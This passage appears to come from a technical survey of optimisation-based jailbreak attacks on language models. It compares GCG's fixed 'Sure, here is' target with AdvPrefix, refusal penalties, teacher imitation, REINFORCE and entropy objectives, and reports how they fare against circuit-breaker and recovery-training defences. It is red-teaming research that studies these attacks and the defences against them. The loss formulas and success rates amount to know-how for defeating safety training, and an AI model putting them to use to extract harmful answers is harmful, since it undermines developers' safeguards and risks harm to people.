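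*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found that an optimised suffix can also make a prefilled opening more dangerous. In Zhu and colleagues' data, however, most low-loss attempts failed even with the suffix still in the prompt.

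## Attack comparisons with other fixed targets

GCG's standard opening can fail because the search never gets the model to write it, or because the model writes it and then gives a useless answer. Several groups still set the target before the search, but changed the target or how the loss scores it. Running the old and new objectives with the same search method shows how much of the weakness came from the target.

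### Why attackers still fix an opening

Nobody can compute the ideal objective, the total probability of all harmful answers, but an attacker could estimate it by sampling many answers to a prompt and having a judge grade them. This is slow when harmful answers are rare. If a prompt gets one in every 1,000 attempts on average, 100 samples will contain none about 90% of the time. A search that compares many candidate suffixes at every step would have to repeat the sampling for each suffix.

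Zhu and colleagues also considered predicting the rest of an answer from the model's current state. They rejected this because existing techniques can predict only a few tokens ahead, while a judge may need hundreds of tokens to recognise a harmful answer. A fixed opening avoids both problems but leaves P(harm | opening) out of the loss. Zhu and colleagues keep the fixed opening and try to choose one that leads to harm. Geisler and colleagues instead accept the extra computation that sampling requires.

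### Openings suited to the model

Their objective, AdvPrefix, replaces "Sure, here is" with an opening chosen for the particular model and request. A good opening has to be one that a prompt can readily elicit, and one that the model usually follows with a complete answer. Zhu and colleagues measure the first property by the opening's probability before the search starts, and the second by prefilling the opening and grading what the model writes next. The combined score amounts to

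score = log P(opening | starting prompt) + w × log P(harm | opening)

With w = 1, this is the logarithm of P(opening) × P(harm | opening), the chance of harm through that opening before the search changes anything. Zhu and colleagues give the second term much more weight, which can make sense because the search raises the first. Suppose one opening starts with probability 0.01 and leads to harm 10% of the time, while another starts with probability 0.0001 and leads to harm 60% of the time. The first has the larger product, 0.001 against 0.00006. But if a strong search can raise either opening's probability to 0.8, the first gives harmful answers 8% of the time and the second 48%. A weaker search might never elicit the second opening, so the best weight depends on the search.

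Longer openings tend to lead to harm more often, but the model is also less likely to produce them. The longest possible opening is the whole harmful answer, a target that Zou and colleagues rejected when they designed GCG.

The prefilling test also can't directly measure the harm rate that matters, the one under the finished adversarial prompt, because that prompt doesn't exist when the attacker chooses the opening. Zhu and colleagues used a handwritten prompt instead and found that the resulting prefilling rates correlated with the attacks' eventual success rates. Their plots pool 50 requests and four models, so part of the correlation could come from some models being easier to attack than others.

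### Several openings at once

A model may have several good ways to begin, and AdvPrefix can accept any of them. Write o₁ … oₘ for the chosen openings. The loss is

L(x) = −log [P(o₁ | x) + … + P(oₘ | x)]

If two openings have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, their separate losses are 1.61 and 1.20, while the joint loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The joint loss is lower because the model will write one or the other half the time.

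Averaging the two losses would work less well. The two openings' probabilities can't add up to more than one, so the average loss can't fall below 0.69, its value when each opening has a probability of 0.5. The log-of-a-sum loss reaches zero if either opening becomes certain, so the search can favor whichever is easier to elicit.

No opening in the set may be the beginning of another, because adding their probabilities would then count some answers twice. If "Sure" had a probability of 0.6 and "Sure, here" 0.5, the sum would be 1.1, since every answer that starts with "Sure, here" also starts with "Sure".

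This loss comes closer to the ideal objective because it adds up the probabilities of several groups of answers instead of one. If every answer that began with a chosen opening were harmful, the sum would be a lower bound on P(harm). In practice some of these answers are harmless, and the loss weights all the chosen openings equally even when their harm rates differ.

### What the new openings changed

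Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the standard and chosen openings on the same 50 AdvBench requests, four times each. The table shows the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, first when GCG added a suffix to the request and then when it wrote the whole prompt. The suffix columns use the longer of the two suffix lengths they tried.

| Harmful answers (%) | Suffix, standard opening | Suffix, one chosen opening | Suffix, several chosen openings | Whole prompt, standard opening | Whole prompt, one chosen opening |
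|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.4 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 14.1 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 47.0 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 7.4 | 51.2 |

The paper's best-known result, a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama 3, is for the whole-prompt setting. In the more common setting, where the attacker adds a suffix to the unchanged request, the rise is from 16% to 70%. Allowing several openings instead of one helped noticeably only on Llama 3.1, and the other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

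The new openings reduced different kinds of failure on different models. On Llama 2, direct refusals stayed at about half of all attempts (49.7% before, 53.5% after), but the harmful share of the remaining answers rose from 52% to 83%. The new openings were therefore no easier to elicit from Llama 2, but they led to harm more often. On Llama 3, both measures improved, with refusals falling from 37.3% to 12.1% and the harmful share of the remaining answers rising from 26% to 79%. Llama 3.1 refused much less often, but answers that changed the subject or treated the request as fiction rose from 17.3% to 30.3%.

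The gains carried over to AutoDAN, an attack that produces more readable prompts. Its success rate on Llama 3 rose from 5.2% to 77.9%, though on the other three models it rose by only 9 to 16 points.

The comparison favours AdvPrefix in two ways. Zhu and colleagues used the same automated judge to choose the openings and to score the attacks, so they may have selected openings that suit that judge. This explains little of the gain on Llama 3, where the whole-prompt rate rose from 14.5% to 84.2% when scored with StrongREJECT. On Llama 3.1 the improvement was smaller when scored with JailbreakBench's judge, from 47.0% to 52.6%. The two attacks also had equal search budgets, but these leave out the work of sampling and grading many prefilled answers to choose the openings, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge is a burden.

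The harmful answers also became more useful to an attacker. A judge preferred the attacked model's answers to those of a model without safety training in about 10% of cases with the standard opening and in 30% to 50% with the chosen openings.

### Do unfamiliar openings escape safety training?

Zhu and colleagues infer from these results that safety training fails to generalise to new openings. To teach a model to recover, developers have to construct harmful openings themselves, and the model could learn to recover from openings like those but not from others. The recovery-training experiments on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 give some support to this, since each kind of training mostly protected best against the kind of harmful text it had used.

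But Zhu and colleagues picked the new openings because the models followed them with harmful answers. This shows that such openings exist, but not that they work because they are unfamiliar. The chosen openings may also commit the model further than the standard one does, as openings taken from real harmful answers seem to. A model with no recovery training could show the same difference between openings.

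Distinguishing between these explanations would require a model whose recovery examples are public, such as Qi and colleagues' modified Llama 2, and two sets of openings matched for length and detail, one similar to the training examples and one not. If the model recovered only from the similar set, the inference would be much better supported. The warning for developers applies in either case, because a model that resists the standard opening can still be easy to attack through another.

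### Penalising refusals

Zhou and colleagues kept the standard opening and added a second term to the loss. Refusals vary much less than harmful answers, so they are an easier thing to describe in advance. The "Don't Say No" loss is

L = L_affirmative + α × L_refusal

where α sets the strength of the penalty. L_refusal covers a fixed list of refusal phrases at each position in a stretch of the answer.

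Zhou and colleagues penalize refusal tokens with the "unlikelihood" loss, −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of a refusal token. This loss is 3.2 when q is 0.96 and 0.01 when q is 0.01, so making an already rare refusal rarer barely lowers it. The more obvious penalty, log q, has no lower limit. Cutting q from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lower it by 4.6, as much as the loss would fall if the probability of the target opening rose from 0.01 to 1.

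The penalty can't replace the affirmative term, because a suffix that makes the model tell a joke also prevents refusals.

Zhou and colleagues also weight early tokens more heavily, to keep a low average loss from hiding an unlikely first token. The weights fall from almost 1 at the first token to 0.5 at the last. As printed, their formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight before taking the logarithm. This only adds a constant to the loss, so it can't change which suffix scores better. The attack presumably multiplies each token's log-probability instead. In that case, of the two ten-token suffixes that tied earlier at a mean loss of 0.31, the one with the unlikely first token rises to 0.38 and the one that spreads its loss evenly stays at 0.31. The search would then choose the second suffix, which is the better attack.

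With the same search method as GCG, the new loss did clearly better on Llama 2, in both the average and the best run. Both attacks succeeded almost every time on Vicuna and Mistral, which left little room for improvement. In the JailbreakBench tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, the new loss beat GCG at every value of α, including zero. The refusal penalty therefore can't account for all of the gain, and some of it may come from the weighting.

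The choice of judge matters here because a test for refusal phrases measures almost exactly what the new term optimises. Zhou and colleagues also used the HarmBench judge, which gave the same ordering but judges incomplete and off-topic answers poorly. To catch answers that agree and then reverse, they built a combined judge from HarmBench, GPT-4 and a model that detects contradictions between sentences. It matched human labels 82% of the time, compared with 80% for HarmBench alone and 74% for the refusal-phrase test.

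### Changing or loosening the template

An easier change is to edit the template by hand. Zhu and colleagues report that Jia, Pang and others (2024) added to the standard opening a phrase in which the model describes its own output as harmful, and that this raised GCG's success rate. One plausible reason is that such a phrase rules out innocent readings of the request, such as the one that turned a question about a bomb into gardening advice. But every request still gets the same wording, whether or not it suits the model.

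*Guiding not Forcing* (2025) instead removes requirements from the target to improve transfer between models. It argues that many different prompts can make a given model answer harmfully, and that some of them work on several models. The affirmative objective accepts only prompts that produce one specific response pattern, so the search can miss prompts that would transfer. The study removed what it calls the response pattern constraint and the token tail constraint. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the source model, the average success rate on the target models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%.

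This supports the view that the standard target is too restrictive, and AdvPrefix's main results don't provide this kind of evidence. An opening chosen because Llama 3 readily writes it may suit another model badly, so good results on the attacked model are weak evidence of transfer to other models.

The loss can also be misleading when one suffix has to work on several requests. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) points out that a request can still contribute loss after the attack on it already works, so the search is still rewarded for lowering the loss on that request.

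Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 2.3 on four requests, and another has 0.65 on each. The first has the lower average, 0.61. But if the software always picks the most probable token, the second produces all four target openings, since each loss is below 0.69, while the first may produce only three. *Breadth Beats Depth* proposes a loss that concentrates on the hardest requests, and reports a higher final success rate. Its choice of final suffix also depends on how many requests a suffix already breaks, not only on the target loss.

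### Imitating an uncensored model

Thompson and Sklar (2024) replaced most of the fixed text with a teacher, a model that answers harmful requests freely. Their attack targets a single compliant first word and optimizes the prompt to make the attacked model resemble the teacher over the rest of the answer. It can compare either the two models' token probabilities or their hidden states. For token probabilities, the loss at each position is the KL divergence, where p is now the teacher's probability for a token and q is the attacked model's. Zhu and colleagues note that the fixed opening is a special case. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 1, the divergence reduces to −log q for that token, and summing over the target gives the affirmative objective.

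In principle, this objective fixes the main omission in the original, because an ordinary teacher gives the search information about the answer's content as well as its first words. Zhu and colleagues see two difficulties. A prompt may be unable to make the attacked model behave like the teacher, in which case the loss stops falling. If the teacher could answer in many ways, it may also take many sampled answers to represent it.

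Matching a teacher can also be too strict. Suppose the teacher starts half its answers with "Here" and half with "Sure", while the attacked model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. The attacked model begins compliantly 95% of the time, yet the KL divergence is 0.86 because it splits the probability between the two words differently from the teacher. The log-of-a-sum loss for the same two words is 0.05.

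### Comparisons with the search held fixed

Most of these proposals were tested with their own models, requests and judges, so their gains are hard to compare. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) built a common software framework and changed one part of the attack at a time. They attacked Gemma-3-12B-it with a fixed search method, a variant of GCG, and optimised suffixes for 15 ClearHarm requests from three random starts each. They then appended each suffix to 100 other ClearHarm requests and scored the answers with a version of StrongREJECT. The score therefore measures how well a suffix optimised for one request works on others.

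Changing the form of the loss brought no consistent gain. A loss that compares the target token's score with the highest score among the other tokens did slightly worse than the standard loss. Adding a reward for attention hijacking also did slightly worse, although an earlier paper by Ben-Tov, Sharif and a third author had found that this reward improved GCG on three other models. A term that steers hidden states along the refusal direction did slightly better than the standard loss.

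Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the standard opening with the answer of a jailbroken copy of the same model, and in another version had the search match that copy's token probabilities. Each change raised the median score by more than half. They conclude that the standard affirmative target is a bottleneck. Because the search method stayed the same throughout, this is the best support so far for the idea behind both AdvPrefix and teacher imitation. The result comes from only one model and 15 requests, though, so it doesn't show how large the gain would be elsewhere.

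In a separate test, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the standard opening and compared 14 search methods on four models, with the same cap on computation for each run. Methods that reached a lower loss generally produced more harmful answers (rank correlation 0.90). This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' tests, in which many low-loss suffixes failed, because a ranking of methods averages over many runs and includes some very weak searches that rarely elicit the opening at all. The affirmative loss can therefore be useful for comparing search methods even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular suffix will work.

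Some changes outside the objective raised scores more than any of the targets did. Starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the median score, but scores also varied much more between runs. The highest scores, above 60% for every suffix, came from putting the request inside a long handwritten template. Most of that success came from the template itself rather than the search.

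## Attack comparisons that score the model's own answers

In the attacks of the previous section, the attacker chooses an opening, an answer or a teacher model before the search begins. An attacker could instead sample the model's own answers during the search, have a judge score them, and edit the prompt to make the harmful ones more likely. The target then becomes whichever harmful answer the model is most likely to give. Geisler and colleagues built an attack of this kind and named it REINFORCE, after the reinforcement learning method it uses.

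### Expected harm as the objective

Let R(y) be the judge's score for an answer y, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The attack looks for the prompt x with the highest expected score:

J(x) = sum over all answers y of P(y | x) × R(y)

If R(y) is the true probability that y is harmful, J(x) equals P(harm | x), the ideal objective, which nobody can compute exactly. Sampling can estimate it, but a gradient-guided search also needs the gradient of J with respect to the prompt. The model generates each answer through a series of discrete token choices, so the attacker can't simply backpropagate through that process.

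The REINFORCE method avoids this problem. The judge compares an answer with the original request, so the answer's score doesn't depend on the suffix and only its probability does. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the prompt,

∇J(x) = sum of R(y) × ∇P(y | x) = sum of P(y | x) × R(y) × ∇log P(y | x)

The second step holds because ∇log P is ∇P divided by P. The result is an average over the model's own answers, so the attacker can estimate it from a few samples. The attacker needs the gradient of each sample's log-probability, which takes the same calculation as the affirmative loss uses for its target opening.

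With few samples the estimate is noisy. Scores are never negative, so the formula pushes every sampled answer upwards, including a refusal with a score of 0.1. Subtracting a baseline from each score reduces the noise without changing the average, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one and the sum of their gradients is therefore zero. Geisler and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline, the mean score of the other answers in the sample:

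weight of answer i = R(yᵢ) − mean of R over the other answers

Suppose the model writes four answers and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each of the others gets 0.1 − (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about −0.27. The loss is

L(x) = −sum of (weight of answer i) × log P(yᵢ | x)

so lowering it makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

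If all four answers have the same score, every weight is zero and the search has no direction to move in. This often happens at the start, when the model refuses every time. To prevent it, Geisler and colleagues compute the baseline as if there were a fifth answer with a score of 0.1. Four answers scored 0 then get a weight of −0.025 each, and the search moves away from all of them. Four answers scored 1 get 0.225 each. In the example above, the first weight stays at 0.8 and the others become −0.2.

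The affirmative loss is a special case of the loss that scores the model's sampled answers. If the "sample" is always the standard opening, with a fixed score of 1 and no baseline, the loss reduces to −log P(opening | x). In these terms, the affirmative objective uses one piece of text, which the model didn't write and no judge scored, to estimate expected harm.

### The compliant opening as a starting point

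Random sampling rarely finds a harmful answer from a well-aligned model, so the attack doesn't rely on it alone. At each step it uses up to four answers:

- the standard compliant opening, which the model extends
- the model's most probable answer
- one random answer
- the most probable harmful answer the search has found so far, if there is one

The opening gets a score of at least 0.5 whatever the judge's verdict, which gives the search an initial target. The attack therefore still starts from "Sure, here is" or a similar opening, but it can switch targets when the model produces a better one.

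In one randomly chosen run on Llama 3 8B, the random answer became harmful at step 7 and the most probable answer at step 17. The compliant opening grew more likely in the early steps, then less likely once the most probable answer was harmful. In this run, the opening seems to have helped start the search and then become unnecessary.

Geisler and colleagues also added the four answers one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, the standard opening alone gave a success rate of 35%. Adding a random answer gave 36%, and extending the opening gave 34%. Adding the best harmful answer found so far raised the rate to 56%, and adding the most probable answer raised it to 73%. Scoring a random answer was not enough by itself. The search improved when it could aim for harmful text the model had produced, and probably also when it could move away from the model's most probable refusal.

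These choices bias the estimate. Expected harm is a consistent objective if the judge is accurate, but Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the loss they minimise in practice is "not strictly consistent".

### Results with the search held fixed

The main comparison used 200 HarmBench requests and five open models, with one attempt per request. The researchers tested both objectives with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which treats each prompt token as an adjustable mixture of tokens and then converts the mixtures back into text.

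| Success rate (%) | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The new objective did better in all ten comparisons. The smallest gain, on Llama 2 with PGD, was ten requests out of 200 and could be chance. On Llama 3, changing the search method while keeping the old objective also raised the rate, from 35% to 57%, so the old objective doesn't fully explain GCG's weak result there.

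Some of the successful answers began with a refusal and gave the harmful content a few sentences later. A search for a compliant opening would have ranked the prompts that produced them poorly, and a test for refusal phrases might have counted the answers as safe.

The size of the gains depends on the judge. With GCG, the same HarmBench judge supplied the reward during the search and scored the final answers. With PGD, a smaller HarmBench judge supplied the reward, so the two judges can be compared. On the first 128 tokens of Gemma 1.1 2B's answers, the judge-based objective had a success rate of 96% by the reward judge and 70% by the final judge. The affirmative objective, which doesn't use a judge, had rates of 66% and 58%. The gap between the judges was 26 points with the judge-based objective and 8 with the affirmative one, which suggests that the search partly fitted its answers to the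 reward judge. The final judge's rate for Gemma still rose, so the gain was partly real. On Llama 3, the final judge's rate at this length was higher with the affirmative objective, 55% against 48%, but the order reversed on longer answers.

Both judges also come from HarmBench and may make the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found by hand labeling that the main HarmBench judge overrates incomplete and unfaithful answers. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in the randomly chosen successes they print, but at least one looks doubtful. The request was for a way to download pirated files without being caught, and the lines shown from the Gemma model's answer advise the user to avoid copyrighted material.

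The table gives both objectives the same number of search steps, but in a timed comparison a REINFORCE step with GCG took 9.4 times as long on average. Most of the extra time is spent scoring candidate prompts against long answers. To check whether this explained the gains, the researchers ran ordinary GCG for ten times its usual number of steps on 50 requests. On Llama 3, REINFORCE still did better at most of the running times compared. This is reasonable evidence that the objective itself helps, at least on that model.

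### Good candidates, poor choices

GCG uses its loss twice in each step, first to shortlist token replacements and then to choose among the resulting prompts. Geisler and colleagues changed these two uses separately on Llama 3 8B.

The gradient of the affirmative loss was sufficient for proposing candidates, as long as the new objective was used to choose among them. With that objective used for selection, even random replacements beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. The new objective's gradient also seemed to help when the affirmative loss was used for selection.

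The affirmative loss therefore seems to fail mainly at ranking candidates. Each step tests hundreds of varied candidates, and the gradient only roughly predicts which replacements will work, so a useful edit can reach the shortlist under either objective. The affirmative loss then often ranks it below a prompt that makes the fixed opening more likely. This fits Liao and Sun's finding that GCG discards many suffixes that would have succeeded.

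The result comes from one model, and the ablations used a sample of 50 requests. It may also depend on testing many candidates per step. With a small batch, a poor gradient might not produce any good candidates to select using the new objective.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence that disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful text while the model is writing it, so that the model can't continue coherently. Recovery training instead teaches a model to return to a refusal.

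The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful answers and on harmless conversations. Write h_old for the original model's hidden state and h_new for that of the model in training. The loss is

L = a × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text + b × ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the model's states on harmful text away from the ones it had before this training, until the two are at right angles. The second term keeps the model's states on harmless text where they were. Training starts with most of the weight on the first term and gradually increases the weight on the second.

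For a model that already refuses well, the researchers deleted the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the answers. If they had kept the requests, the model's refusal behaviour could have stopped the states they wanted to disrupt from appearing. The defence therefore targets the conditional harm rate and doesn't depend on a particular opening.

On Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3% and that of GCG from 44.5% to 2.5%. The model's score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. These results are much stronger than those of recovery training, but the GCG test used the affirmative objective, which gives the search no information about what comes after the opening.

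Geisler and colleagues attacked the same defended model with both objectives. They also tried openings that AdvPrefix had chosen for the undefended Llama 3, using them either as the fixed target or as the starting point for REINFORCE.

| Success rate on Llama 3 8B (%) | Affirmative loss, standard opening | Affirmative loss, AdvPrefix opening | REINFORCE, standard opening | REINFORCE, AdvPrefix opening |
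|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 35 | 70 | 73 | 81 |
| With circuit breakers | 2 | 14 | 23 | 48 |

When only the objective changes, the attack success rate rises from 2% to 23%. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which an attack had already broken the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful answers that model gave. If the attack had failed on all the other requests, its success rate over the full set would be at most about 37%, because the best comparable attack on the undefended model succeeded on 73%.

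The 48% in the table has no such restriction, and the fair comparison is with the 14% that the same openings achieved with the old loss. Better openings and a better loss each helped, and using both helped most. On the undefended model, either change alone produced most of the available gain.

A successful attack on the defended model may also be less useful to the attacker. Geisler and colleagues note that the model's answers often break down into stuttering towards the end. The judge's yes-or-no verdict doesn't measure how much useful content came before the stuttering.

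*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024), an earlier test, found the defence weaker still under a stronger kind of attack. The attack optimises the numerical vectors that represent the input tokens, and the result need not correspond to real text. The original evaluation reported a 9.6% success rate for this type of attack on Llama 3. Changing the optimiser and the starting text raised it to 51.7%, and judging 20 answers per request raised it to 100%. The same method reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. An attacker needs the weights to do this, so it's a realistic threat to open models but not to hosted ones. Schwinn and Geisler treat it mainly as a sanity check on claims of strong robustness.

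### A retest with a different judge

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, included REINFORCE with GCG among five attacks. They come from the same Munich department as Geisler and colleagues, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but they used other models and the StrongREJECT judge. They ran each attack on 100 HarmBench requests and sampled many answers at every step, which let them split the chance of harm into two parts:

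P(harm) = P(no refusal) × P(harm | no refusal)

On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG steadily raised the first factor and hardly changed the second. This was expected, because the affirmative objective rewards compliance but not harmful content. REINFORCE was expected to raise the second factor too, but its curves looked very similar. According to the paper, the reason is unclear.

This is consistent with the higher success rates in Geisler and colleagues' paper, since an attack can succeed much more often by suppressing refusals more effectively. But it casts doubt on the simplest explanation for those gains, that rewarding harm makes the model's compliant answers more harmful. It is also consistent with the attention-hijacking study, in which optimised suffixes made answers with a prefilled opening more harmful. An answer can start with the opening and still end in a refusal, so a suffix that prevents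 late refusals would raise the rate of harmful answers without changing P(harm | no refusal).

If suppressing refusals is most of what these attacks do, a much simpler objective might work nearly as well. Beyer and colleagues tried one that has neither a target nor a judge. It makes the model as uncertain as possible about its first token, by maximising the entropy

H = −sum over tokens of p × log p

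If the model starts with "I" 96% of the time and with one other token the remaining 4%, the entropy of its first token is 0.17 nats. If the two tokens are equally likely, it is 0.69 nats. A suffix that raises this entropy weakens the model's tendency to open with a refusal, without specifying what it should write instead.

| GCG success rate (%) | Affirmative, 1 answer | Entropy, 1 answer | Affirmative, best of 50 | Entropy, best of 50 |
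|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 6 | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 29 | 79 | 84 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B after recovery training | 4 | 1 | 52 | 55 |

With one answer per request, the entropy objective was clearly worse. With 50 answers, it did about as well as the other objective on every model except the one with circuit breakers, where neither did well. Sampling more answers explains part of the gain, because 50 answers to the plain request were enough to break Llama 3.1 on 46% of requests. The rest came from disturbing a single token, which is about the strongest support attack results could give the shallow-alignment account.

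The last row shows the recovery-trained Llama 2 from Qi and colleagues' work. Beyer and colleagues conjecture that it learned to recover only from the kind of opening in its training data, and that the entropy objective produces other kinds. That would match Zhu and colleagues' suspicion about unfamiliar openings. However, the affirmative objective did almost as well on this model, and even a 1% success rate per answer would give about a 39% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts, so repeated sampling alone could explain much of the result.

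Sampling answers also takes much less computation than searching. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step takes as much computation as writing 92 answers, and one REINFORCE step as much as writing 392. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation may therefore do better with a few search steps and many answers than with a better objective and one answer.

*Claudini* (2026), a project on automated discovery of attack algorithms, also includes REINFORCE in its benchmark, but it replaces the judge's reward and ranks methods by loss. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether rewarding harmful answers works.

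### A target that changes during the search

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* keeps the form of the affirmative loss but updates its target throughout the search. In each round, the model writes a batch of answers to the current prompt. GPT-4o rates them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal, and the beginning of the highest-rated answer becomes the target for the next few edits. These edits change which answers are likely, so the next round starts with a new batch.

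In the four-answer example, this method would give all the weight to the answer scored 0.9 and ignore the others, whereas REINFORCE also pushes the others down. The method's advantage over a fixed opening is that the model has just produced the target itself, so the target is unlikely to be very hard to elicit again. In two example runs, some early targets read like refusals or were only partly harmful, and the harmful targets that led to success appeared in later rounds.

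The paper reports a 100% success rate on 40 open models, using 100 AdvBench requests for each. That figure is less informative than it looks, because attacks could run for unlimited rounds and succeeded if the answer from any round passed. If each round had only a 1% chance of passing, an attack would succeed within 300 rounds 95% of the time. The number of rounds is a better measure of how hard a model is to break. Attacks took 13.7 rounds on average, but the average for GPT-OSS-20B was 65, and one request to another model took 926.

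In a second comparison, the researchers capped the search at 30 rounds and gave the other attacks what they considered an equal number of edits. The new attack takes its default search procedure from COLD-Attack, an existing method with a fixed target.

| Success rate (%) | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42 | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| COLD-Attack | 35 | 51 | 13 | 89 |
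| REINFORCE | 27 | 54 | 64 | 65 |
| *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* | 100 | 98 | 98 | 99 |

The gap between the last two rows is large, but the comparison favours the new method in several ways. The same GPT-4o scorer selected its targets and decided which attacks had succeeded, an overlap that also inflated PGD's rates under its reward judge. The new method also lengthens its suffix and samples more answers for difficult requests, so the moving target isn't the only difference. COLD-Attack is the closest comparison to a control for the search procedure, and it averages 47% against the new method's 98.8%, but it doesn't increase its effort on difficult requests either.

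The REINFORCE row is hard to reconcile with Geisler and colleagues' results. They found that REINFORCE more than doubled GCG's success on Llama 3, but here it did worse than GCG. GCG reached only 27% on Vicuna, compared with 86% in their tests. The new comparison used fewer search steps, different requests and a stricter definition of success. It may also have used a different version of REINFORCE, since the paper describes computing the weights from its own GPT-4o ratings. The new comparison is therefore weak evidence against the original result, but it does show that the ranking of objectives can change with the set-up.

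All of these attacks need access to the model's weights, or at least its gradients, and most of the tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The effect of model size is uncertain. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that GCG's success fell as models grew. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* found a similar trend within the Qwen2.5 family, where the average number of rounds rose from 2 for the smallest model to 56 for the 32-billion-parameter model. But among eleven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average ranged from 1.6 rounds for Llama 3.1 8B to 55 for Gemma 7B. A model's training seems to matter at least as much as its size.
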